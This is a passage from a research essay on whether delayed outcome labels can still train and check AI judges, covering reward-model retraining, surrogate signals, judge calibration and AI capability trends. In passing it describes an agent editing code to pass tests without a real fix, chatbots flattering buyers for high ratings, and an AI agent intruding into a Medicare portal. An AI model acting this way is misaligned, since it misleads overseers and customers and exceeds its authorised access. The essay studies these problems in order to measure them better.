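| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
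| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |

The gains were smaller for chatbots. Three rounds raised the win rate from 21.3 to 24.5 percent for Pythia 1B and from 66.1 to 69.5 percent for Qwen2.5. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries instead, Pythia 1B's win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent.

Later rounds helped less. In one series with Pythia 1B, the win rate rose from 59.7 percent after the first round to 68.6, 71.7, 74.4 and 74.9 percent after the next four. The last round added only half a percentage point, so repeated retraining on one set of old labels seems to reach a limit.

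Most of the gain comes from a second change rather than from the weights. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues move that starting point forward after each round, which lets the model change more. In a separate comparison, standard training had a win rate of 59.6 percent, standard training with the moving starting point had 67.5 percent, and the full method with two rounds had 68.6 percent. The retrained reward model therefore added about 1 of the 9 points gained. Each figure comes from a single run, so that point could be due to chance.

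The weights were close to 1, so a small effect is unsurprising. The experiments show that a language model can keep improving without new labels, but they are weak evidence for importance weighting.

A reward model can also become outdated quickly. A standard run with Pythia 1B took about nine hours on eight graphics processors, and the method with three rounds took about eleven. If the judged system can change enough in a working day to make the judge outdated, outcomes that take 90 days to arrive can't correct the judge during training.

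### When old outcomes should transfer

The easiest case is a new agent that makes the same kinds of errors as the old one, but in different proportions. This is covariate shift, so a judge can still learn from the old labels, and weighting the old examples can correct estimates of its accuracy. The shelf-life results are encouraging for this case, although Singh and colleagues didn't check whether the newer models made the same kinds of mistakes.

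Weights can't correct for a kind of error that the old agent never made, just as they couldn't correct for the login changes that the old judge always blocked. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so in theory a weight always exists. In practice, if the old agent made a certain error once in 100,000 changes, a sample of 1,000 changes has a 99 percent chance of not including it. The judge may still catch the error from its general knowledge of programming, but we can't tell from the old outcomes whether it will.

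Transfer is most misleading when the new agent's work looks like the old agent's good work for a different reason. Suppose the old agent added tests to a change only after running them, so tests were a sign of care. The new agent adds tests to almost every change, whether or not it has run them.

| | Old agent, share of changes | Old agent, defect rate | New agent, share of changes | New agent, defect rate |
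| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes with tests | 30% | 5% | 95% | 15% |
| Changes without tests | 70% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| All changes | 100% | 15.5% | 100% | 15.25% |

Reweighting the old labels to the new mix gives an estimated defect rate of 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%, but the true rate is 15.25%. The unweighted old rate is almost right, by coincidence. Reweighting makes the estimate worse because it gives more influence to the labels that have become misleading. A judge trained on the old outcomes would likewise give the new agent's tests too much weight.

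To find out which case applies, the team can inspect a random sample of the new agent's changes and compare the defect rate for each kind of change with the rate in the old labels. Among 100 changes with tests, it can expect to find about 15 defects instead of the 5 expected from the old labels, which is too large a difference to be chance. The team should then stop using the old labels for changes with tests, but it can keep using them for changes without tests.

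The same sample can reveal new kinds of error. If reviewers find 60 defects, all of familiar kinds, new kinds probably make up less than 5 percent of the defects that reviewers can recognise.

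## Can faster signals stand in for an outcome that is still pending?

Even if the outcome of a code change takes 90 days, a failed test, a monitoring alert or an early revert can suggest within the first week that the change was defective. These are surrogate signals, early measurements used in place of a pending outcome. They can reveal new conditions within days, but only if their relation to the outcome hasn't also changed.

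### Learning when feedback is already obsolete

If conditions change abruptly every D steps and feedback also takes D steps to arrive, all feedback is out of date when it arrives and cannot help. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) shows that learning is still possible if an early signal has a stable relation to the outcome. Its example is a site that recommends books. A book's popularity and the chance that a user downloads it change quickly, but the chance that a user who downloads it then reads it stays the same. The site sees downloads at once and can use old records to estimate how likely a downloaded book is to be read.

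The formal setting is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K actions and sees only the result of the action it picked. For code review, imagine a team that chooses each day which of several prompts to give the judge. The day ends in one of S signal states, ranging from "no test failures or reverts" to "many of both". D days later, the team learns the day's reward, such as the share of approved changes that proved sound. Two quantities determine how good an action is:

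- p_t(s given a) is the probability of signal s after action a at time t. It can change.
- θ(s) is the average reward that follows signal s. It stays fixed, and once the signal is known, the action makes no further difference.

The expected reward of action a is the sum of p_t(s given a) · θ(s) over all signals. Vernade and colleagues' algorithm, NSD-UCRL2, estimates the two parts from different data:

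1. For each action, it counts how often each signal followed in the latest W rounds. These counts have no delay.
2. For each signal, it averages all the rewards that have arrived, however old they are.
3. It combines the two into the highest expected reward that is still plausible for each action, then picks the action with the highest figure. This optimism makes it try actions it knows little about.

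Only the reward averages use delayed data, and θ never changes, so NSD-UCRL2 incurs the loss from delay only once. A learner that ignores the signals incurs it again after every change in conditions. With Γ changes, that learner's loss from delay can be proportional to (Γ + 1)D, compared with S(D + 1) for NSD-UCRL2. The signals therefore reduce the loss from delay when there are more changes in conditions than signal states.

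In simulations with 8,000 rounds, four actions and three signals, the best action changed every 2,000 rounds and rewards arrived up to 1,000 rounds late. NSD-UCRL2 lost less reward than two standard algorithms that ignore signals. With long delays, even an algorithm given the exact times when conditions changed kept losing reward at a steady rate if it ignored the signals.

Vernade and colleagues also tested an imperfect link between signal and reward. In some rounds, the signal was pure noise and the reward depended directly on the action. In a simple test without delay or drift, such rounds did little harm when they made up 10 percent of the total. At 30 percent, NSD-UCRL2 failed if the direct effect favoured a different action, while a standard algorithm that ignored the signals still learned the right action.

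### How much is a stable link worth?

Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, work out when signals help in the worst case. They measure performance by regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. If the best prompt would have lost 200 over the whole period and the team's choices lost 320, the regret is 120. (Vernade and colleagues compare the learner with the best action in each round, which is a harder standard.)

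The table gives the regret rates for T rounds and a delay of d, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The example has 10 prompts, five signal states and a delay of 90 days, and runs for 1,000 days.

| Link from signal to loss | Regret rate | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can change arbitrarily | √((K + d)T) | √(100 × 1,000) ≈ 316 |
| Fixed probability law | √((K + min{S, d})T) | √(15 × 1,000) ≈ 122 |

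When the link from signal to loss is arbitrary, a learner with signals has the same rate as one without them, so the signals don't help. Whether signals help depends only on that link, not on whether the relation between actions and signals is stable.

The comparison of 316 with 122 overstates the benefit of the signals, because the rate for a fixed law leaves out a start-up penalty proportional to (d + 1)√S. Esposito and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this penalty in the worst case. In the example it is about 203, enough to cancel the whole advantage over 1,000 days. Over 10,000 days the two rates are 1,000 and 387, so the signals still help after the same penalty is added.

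This drawback arises because the learner must first estimate the loss that follows each signal. For each signal state, Esposito and colleagues' algorithm, MetaBIO, waits for the real losses until it has seen as many of them as there are rounds of delay. After that, it uses the state's estimated loss immediately. With five states and a 90-day delay, learning all the estimates takes at least 450 days of outcomes.

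More detailed signals take longer to learn. Seven yes-or-no signals have 128 possible combinations, more than the 90 days of delay, so the worst-case advantage disappears. In a simulation with a delay of 100 rounds, the benefit of signals shrank as the number of states rose from 4 to 12.

### The surrogate index

Economists and medical researchers have long used early measurements in place of later outcomes. Cancer trials, for example, may measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome. They fit the prediction on older data that contain both the early measurements and the outcome, then apply it to a new experiment that has only the early measurements.

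Suppose the company wants to know whether a new coding agent causes fewer defects than the old one. It assigns tasks to the two agents at random and records what happens to each change in its first week. It also has first-week records and 90-day outcomes for last year's changes.

| First week | Defective by day 90, last year | Old agent's changes | New agent's changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No problems | 3% | 80% | 88% |
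| Test failure | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Early revert | 60% | 5% | 3% |

The surrogate index of a change is last year's defect rate for its first-week record. The average is 0.80 × 3% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.05 × 60% = 8.4 percent for the old agent and 6.2 percent for the new one. The team can therefore estimate after a week that the new agent lowers the defect rate by 2.2 points. This estimate depends on three assumptions:

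- Unconfoundedness: apart from what the team has recorded, nothing that affects the outcome also influences which agent gets a task. Random assignment takes care of this.
- Surrogacy: two changes with the same first-week record have the same chance of being defective, whichever agent wrote them.
- Comparability: each first-week record leads to the same defect rate now as it did last year. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes this as the same underlying relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes in both sets of data.

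Surrogacy fails if, for example, the new agent edits its code until the tests pass without fixing the underlying problem. Suppose 6 percent of its apparently problem-free changes are defective, instead of 3 percent. Its true defect rate is then 8.9 percent, so it is worse than the old agent despite having better early signals, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

Comparability fails if the new reporting service makes problem-free changes riskier for both agents. If 6 percent of those changes now prove defective, the true defect rates are 10.8 percent for the old agent and 8.9 percent for the new one. The estimated rates are wrong, but the new agent is still better by 1.9 points, close to the estimated 2.2.

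A third problem is confounding between the early signals and the outcome. Suppose some parts of the codebase are hard to work on, but nobody has recorded which, and changes there have both more test failures and more late defects. Test failures then look more important in last year's data than they are, and the index exaggerates the benefit of an agent that avoids them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this can happen even if the early measurements capture everything the treatment does. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for such cases.

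Athey and colleagues point out that the team can't test surrogacy with these data, because it has no outcomes for the changes in the experiment.

### Do early signals lead to the right decisions?

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a California job-training programme with known long-term results. They hid those results for one site, Riverside, and estimated them from early results there and data from three other sites. Employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters were enough to get close to the programme's true effect over nine years. For employment rates, the standard error was 35 percent smaller than with the actual nine-year results. But all four sites ran the same kind of programme in the same state, so they are more plausibly comparable than data from before and after a change of coding agent.

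Online platforms run thousands of short experiments on product changes but care about the effects months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, many from 15 such platforms. The participants largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time.

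That figure is less impressive than it seems, because most experiments find no clear effect and both decisions are to do nothing. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) also looks at the changes Netflix would have launched. Of those that a two-week surrogate index would have selected, 79 percent also passed at two months. The index would have selected only 65 percent of the changes that passed at two months.

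Early results sometimes reverse, particularly when a change affects quality. Facebook removed some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Something similar could happen in code review if a judge approves quick fixes that pass every test but make the codebase harder to maintain.

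### Calibrating a cheap judge to trusted labels

A judge's score can itself be the surrogate signal. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses a cheap judge to score every response from an AI system and collects labels from a more trusted source for a small sample. It then fits a calibration function that translates each score into an expected label. The basic version requires only that a higher score never leads to a lower expected label, and it preserves the average label. A second version also accounts for response length, because judges often favour long answers.

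The calibration may not carry over to another system. If a new system writes long, confident and wrong answers, the judge may overrate them even though the questions haven't changed. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend getting about 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new system or period and calculating the average of

trusted label − f(judge's score).

If the average is close to zero, the team can keep the calibration. If it differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the team should recalibrate or stop reporting levels, such as "this system's average quality is 0.72". It may still report which system is better if the error is too small to change the order. The team should also withhold levels if a new system's scores fall outside the range of the calibration data.

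The main test used 4,961 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous language models. Five systems answered each question. Four were versions of Llama with different sizes, prompts or random seeds, and the fifth had instructions to give bad answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted labels.

With trusted labels for 5 percent of about 5,000 questions, the method put 99 percent of pairs of systems in the right order at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Averaged over all sample sizes and labelling rates, the figure was 94 percent, compared with 91 percent for the raw scores. (Four of the ten pairs include the deliberately bad system, which makes ranking easier.)

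Calibration mattered much more for levels, where it reduced the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95 percent confidence intervals from raw scores never contained the true value, while the best intervals from calibrated scores did about 95 percent of the time. The check also worked as intended on the bad system, whose quality the calibrated scores overstated by 0.31. In a separate test on code, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 0.065, which is a reason for extra care when the same model writes and reviews a company's code.

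Errors can cancel out in an average, and a small sample can miss a real error. In the example with two agents, the index put the new agent's defect rate at 6.2 percent when it was 8.9 percent. A check with 200 outcomes would detect that error less than a third of the time. The team would need about 800 outcomes to detect it 80 percent of the time.

Calibration also goes wrong if the share of good outcomes changes. In another test, Landesberg and Narayan calibrated on samples with 30 or 70 percent positive cases, when the actual share was about 51 percent. The estimates were too low or too high by 0.14.

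Suppose a test fails for 50 percent of defective code changes and 5 percent of sound ones. If 10 percent of changes are defective, a change that fails has a 53 percent chance of being defective, and one that passes has a 5.5 percent chance. If the defect rate rises to 20 percent, the test fails for 14 percent of all changes. Estimating the defect rate with the old probabilities then gives 0.14 × 53% + 0.86 × 5.5% = 12%, far below the true 20 percent.

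The test hasn't changed, so the team can solve for the defect rate r instead. If r × 50% + (1 − r) × 5% = 14%, then r is 20%. This correction assumes the test still catches the same share of defects. That is reasonable if the failure is a symptom of the defect, but not if a new agent makes defects that the test can't detect. Landesberg and Narayan found that a correction of this kind stayed accurate when the share of positives changed. When the share stayed the same, its confidence intervals were nine times as wide as those from calibration.

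GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels in the main test on request, so none of them were delayed outcomes. The experiment therefore shows how well a cheap judge can approximate an expensive one, but not how well either predicts what happens 90 days later.

### Simulating the outcome

Another way to avoid the wait is to simulate the outcome, as *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does for chatbots that give advice. Such chatbots usually learn from ratings people give right after a conversation, before they know whether the advice was good. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by making a product sound better than it is.

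In the main experiments, a chatbot helped a simulated customer choose among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, decided what to buy and compared two conversations. Standard training collected this comparison immediately, while RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) first showed the customer the simulated result of the purchase, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution. Each training set had 10,000 comparisons.

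Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people, with 10 shopping scenarios. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| | Immediate ratings | Simulated hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
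| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. An AI judge trained only on their first impressions would have rated the chatbots about the same.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. The chatbot then can't improve the simulated result by exaggerating. This protects against manipulation, but the simulation can still be inaccurate. The shopping experiment left little room for error because a table listed every product's features. A software company could run each change in an isolated copy of its product, but a copy from March wouldn't contain the new reporting service, so the column rename would pass in the simulation and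 break the reports in real use.

### The check on the link is also late

To find out whether problem-free changes still have a 3 percent defect rate, the team has to wait 90 days for the outcomes of recent ones, so a check in June tests the link as it was in March. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) has the same limitation over a longer period. After the first month, its surrogate index gave almost the same estimated effects as actual 18-month revenue, but the researchers could confirm this only once the 18 months had passed.

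Signals can still reduce the loss of accuracy, because they leave only part of the drift exposed to the full delay. Suppose the defect rate drifts by 0.001 a day, which gives a delay term of 0.09 in the earlier error bound. If four fifths of that drift shows up in the mix of first-week signals and one fifth is a change in what the signals predict, the term becomes 7 × 0.0008 + 90 × 0.0002, or about 0.024. If all the drift is in the link, it stays at 0.09. (This is a derivation from the earlier formula, not a published result.)

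The team can limit the damage from a broken link between early signals and the final outcome by checking the link regularly. Monthly checks would usually find a clear break after 90 to 120 days, plus the time needed to collect enough outcomes, which is about eight days for 800 outcomes at 100 labels a day. Without checks, the error could last indefinitely. If some failures surface early, the team can shorten the wait by comparing the first week's signals with defects found by day 30, before the full 90-day record is available.

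Using several different kinds of signal could give an even earlier warning. If test failures fall after the switch to a new agent but monitoring alerts don't, the team has reason to distrust the tests weeks before the outcomes arrive. Surrogacy also becomes more plausible as the signals cover more of the ways a change can go wrong. But signals can all miss the same problem, and neither tests nor alerts will reveal one that appears only in the quarterly accounts. None of these studies measures how often disagreement between signals reveals that a signal no longer tracks the outcome. The workshop participants generally preferred simple signals to elaborate indices, and they found it hard to do better than an early reading of the long-term measure itself. For code review, that would be the number of defects found in the first week or two.

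Regular checks also have limited evidence to draw on. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms' checks often have little power to detect a failed assumption, partly because the platforms have few long experiments to learn from. A software company has an advantage because every approved change eventually has an outcome. But to learn whether the link between early signals and outcomes usually holds after a change of coding agent, the company can count each past replacement as only one test, and it may have had three or four. The workshop participants also expected simple early signals to do worse after radical changes to a product.

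Athey and colleagues suggest building a "library" of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. A software company could start one by recording, for each new agent, the defect rate predicted from first-week signals and the actual rate at day 90. It would have to keep tracking changes for the full 90 days, even after acting on the early signals.

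## Do outcome labels stay informative when AI systems improve faster than outcomes resolve?

A company may switch to a better coding agent before the old one's 90-day outcomes arrive, and the new agent's outcomes will take just as long. Whether outcome labels are still useful depends on how long they take to arrive compared with how quickly AI systems change.

### Doublings per delay

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks their progress with the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements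 in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

If an outcome takes D days and the horizon doubles every T days, the number of doublings per delay is

k = D / T,

and the horizon grows by a factor of 2^k while the label is pending.

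| Outcome | Delay | k, doubling every 89 days | k, every 3.6 months | k, every 196 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-day forecasting questions | 1 day | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Medicare portal incident | about 2 months | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Code defects, with a 90-day wait | 90 days | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Citations of the 2025 papers in the earlier tests | 7 to 19 months | 2.4 to 6.5 | 1.9 to 5.3 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
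| ForecastBench, a test for forecasters | 7 days to 10 years | 0.08 to 41 | 0.06 to 33 | 0.04 to 19 |

A next-day label describes almost the same system that is in use when it arrives. A 90-day label is roughly one doubling old, and a citation count can be several doublings old. (The ten-year figures aren't predictions, since nobody knows whether the trend will last.)

In the Medicare incident, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme in June 2026, and the intrusion came to light only in August. A forecasting question resolves on a fixed date, but this outcome stayed unknown until someone noticed the intrusion. Better monitoring can shorten this kind of delay, but it can't make citations accumulate faster.

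For a company, the relevant pace is how often it replaces its own agent. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, and the median model to reach the top has stayed there for about seven weeks. A company that always used the leading model would usually replace its agent before the first 90-day outcome arrived. A company has complete outcomes for its current agent only after the agent has been in use for 90 days. It therefore has them for half of the agent's time in use if it keeps the agent for 180 days, and for about three quarters if it keeps the agent for a year.

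### Why capability is only a rough guide to errors

In the simplest model, an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work. An agent with horizon h then completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h). If the horizon is 16 hours, a 14-minute task fails about 1 percent of the time, and doubling the horizon roughly halves the failure rate.

Real agents don't fail so evenly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures depended heavily on the task, so a longer horizon might eliminate some kinds of failure and leave others as common as before.

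Doublings of the time horizon also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

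Measurements of how fast AI systems improve are uncertain. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. In a separate note on limitations, METR (2026) warns that time horizons in different fields can differ by orders of magnitude.

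The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

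METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software problems that a program can score, and AI performance on real work seems to improve more slowly. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its own research. In March, the company's agents completed 23 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by autumn they completed 46 percent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

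The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled, but the failure rate fell only from 77 to 54 percent. If the two measurements were seven months apart, the failure rate was halving about every 14 months on the shorter tasks and every 17 months on the longer ones. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, and if the tasks got harder, that would hide some of the improvement.

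In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the overestimate is growing. If he is right, labels go out of date more slowly than the table suggests.

AI may also improve more slowly in the fields where outcomes take longest. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the improvement in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is slow to confirm (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A doubling time measured on software tasks could therefore overstate how much a system's research ideas improve while its earlier ideas accumulate citations.

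### A label set that is a year old

Suppose, for illustration, an agent's failure rate halves every four months. If 12-month-old labels show 100 failures per 10,000 cases, the current system would have 12.5. If the rate instead halves every 14 or 17 months, as in the calculation from OpenAI's figures, the current system would have about 55 or 61.

With the four-month rate, the failure rate estimated from the old labels is eight times the actual rate, but the difference is less than one percentage point. Someone who only wants to know whether the agent is right at least 98 percent of the time can still use the old labels.

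The error matters more for deciding how to treat the judge's rejections. Suppose a judge catches every failure but also rejects 50 sound changes per 10,000 changes. A year ago, it rejected 150 per 10,000, and 100 of those rejections, or two thirds, were correct. Now it rejects 62.5, and only 12.5, or one in five, are correct. A team that relied on the old labels would trust each rejection far too much.

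New labels also become less informative as failures become rarer. To estimate a failure rate with a standard error of 20 percent of its value, a team needs to observe about 25 failures. That took about 2,500 labels a year ago and takes about 20,000 now. At 100 labels a day, collecting them took 25 days then and takes 200 now, in addition to the 90-day delay. The failure rate halves every four months, so once it is below about 20 per 10,000, it halves again before the team can collect 25 failures.

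The remaining failures may also be of a different kind. In the earlier example, a previously rare kind of defect grew to four fifths of all defects, and 1,000 old labels were then only as informative as about 155 new ones.

### How many true labels can a judge replace?

A team with few outcomes for its current agent could try to supplement them with the judge's verdicts, which are inexpensive and available immediately. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, its verdicts can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

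They consider methods that combine a small set of true labels with a much larger set of verdicts. The basic method, called prediction-powered inference, estimates the system's success rate as

average verdict on the large set + average of (true outcome − verdict) on the labelled set,

where both the verdict and the outcome are 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The second average corrects the judge's bias. An improved version gives the verdicts less weight if they are poor predictors of the outcome, so it never does worse than the true labels alone, provided the weight is chosen correctly.

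The proof has two parts. Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased method can do better than the improved version. Even with unlimited verdicts, it multiplies the effective number of true labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and outcomes. They then look for the largest possible ρ² when the judge agrees with the true outcomes no more often than the system succeeds. Both rates have to be at least 50 percent. Checking every point where the maximum could lie gives a limit of ½, so the factor is at most 2.

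For example, suppose the system fails on 100 of 10,000 cases and the judge is also wrong on 100. The judge is most informative if it catches all 100 failures and wrongly rejects 100 sound cases. Every case it approves is then sound, and half of the cases it rejects are failures. The variance that remains within the two groups is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, compared with 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 without the judge, so the team needs about half as many labels.

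A judge that approved everything would also be wrong on 100 cases, so it would agree with the outcomes 99 percent of the time but save no labels. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge is useful.

A more accurate judge could reduce the number of labels needed by a larger factor. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, that factor is at most 2/ε, so a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could in principle reduce the labels needed by a factor of up to 20.

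A judge's verdicts can reduce the number of outcome labels needed by even less when the system is more accurate than the judge. Suppose the task is to choose between two answers, and the system is right whenever the judge would be and in some other cases too. Whenever the system is wrong, the judge prefers the same wrong answer and approves the mistake. The verdicts can then reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 1.125, from 1,000 to 889. The judge also ranks such systems in reverse order of accuracy, because it disagrees with each additional correct answer.

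### Savings in practice

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings factor on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, in which experts compared chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below 2 on both, and often far below it on MMLU. The only exception was on MMLU, when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded 2 for a model that was 5 percent less accurate, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are now old, but the proof applies to any judge that meets its conditions.

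It also shows what happens to a judge that stays the same while the agent improves. The next table uses the judge from the year-old label set, which catches every failure and wrongly rejects 50 sound changes per 10,000. The agent's failure rate halves every four months, and the team wants a standard error of 20 percent of that rate. (The figures are a derivation from Dorner and colleagues' formula, with unlimited verdicts.)

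| Month | Failures per 10,000 | True labels needed alone | Greatest saving factor | True labels needed with the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 2,500 | 3.0 | 830 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 2,500 |
| 8 | 25 | 10,000 | 1.5 | 6,700 |
| 12 | 12.5 | 20,000 | 1.25 | 16,000 |

At first, the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent and saves two thirds of the labels. After a year, it makes four times as many mistakes as the agent and saves a fifth of the labels, because the agent has improved and not because the judge has become worse.

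These true labels have to come from the current agent, because the judge's bias can differ from one system to another. In code review, those labels are still pending. At month 0, the judge reduces the time needed to collect them from 25 days to about 8, but the first label still takes 90 days to arrive, so the total falls only from 115 days to 98.

A team can sometimes avoid the limit. Some work is much easier to check than to do, so a judge can be far more accurate than the system it evaluates. A team may also have enough data to train a specialised judge. Finally, the proof covers only methods that assume nothing in advance about the judge's errors on the new system, so a team that can predict those errors from experience with earlier systems can do better than the limit.

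### The case that labels expire

On the most pessimistic view, outcome labels lose their value as systems improve. Developers remove the failures they know how to remove, so the remaining failures are likely to be those with the fewest examples in the old labels. This could happen again with each new generation, until the old labels mostly describe problems that no longer occur.

On this view, a judge trained on old labels should gradually lose its advantage over an untrained one as doublings accumulate. The best evidence for this view is the reward model whose accuracy on artificial tasks fell, at some points to near chance, while a language model was trained against that reward model. In the shelf-life study, judges trained on weaker models' answers kept most of their gain on stronger models' answers, which is evidence against a rapid loss. But the study covered only two generations and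 excluded questions that no older model could solve.

### The case for a constant, measurable lag

On a more optimistic view, the judge is always behind, but a steady lag is easy to correct. If failure rates halve every four months, they fall to about 60 percent of their old value in 90 days. A team whose latest labels show 20 failures per 10,000 can estimate the current rate at about 12.

The team can test this with its records by dividing the new agent's eventual failure rate by the old agent's for each past replacement. If the view is right, that ratio should be about the same for replacements made after equal intervals. METR's doubling time stayed stable under reanalysis, which mildly supports the view. However, METR measures the best models across the industry, and a company that replaces its agent twice a year sees only two jumps in that time.

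There is also evidence that the pace has changed. METR spent 11 weeks examining AI development at Anthropic. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's Claude models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. If failure rates also began to fall twice as fast, the correct multiplier for 90 days would be 36 percent instead of 60, and a team that kept using the old one would overestimate the failure rate by about two thirds.

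That acceleration is uncertain. METR's overall estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

A team can allow for the judge's errors in a similar way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the judge's true and false positive rates to estimate a system's quality. In the running example, the team would count the rejections and subtract the 50 it expects to be wrong.

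This works well only while failures are common. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 60 of the new agent's sound changes per 10,000, but the team still assumes 50. The team then estimates 110 failures when there are really 100, an error of 10 percent, but 22.5 when there are really 12.5, an error of 80 percent. As the agent improves, the team has to know the judge's error rate more precisely, which again takes labels on the current agent's work.

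The team needs fewer true labels if the judge improves along with the agent. If the judge's needless rejections also halve every four months, the saving factor in the table stays at 3, and the team needs about 6,700 true labels after a year instead of 16,000. Even 6,700 is eight times as many as the team needed at the start.

### The case that judgement carries over

The third possibility is that a judge learns general habits rather than a list of past mistakes. A reviewer who has seen many failed code changes may learn to check what else uses a database column, or to distrust a test that never runs the new code. Those habits should help in reviewing work from any agent. A judge built on a newer model may also apply the same lessons better.

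If outcome labels stay informative, most of the gain from old labels should last through several generations of AI systems and carry over to new kinds of case. The shelf-life study supports the first prediction over a short period. So does the best of the citation judges, which scored as well on the following year's papers as on earlier ones. The evidence on new kinds of case is weaker, because training the citation judge only on computer science made it noticeably less accurate on physics.

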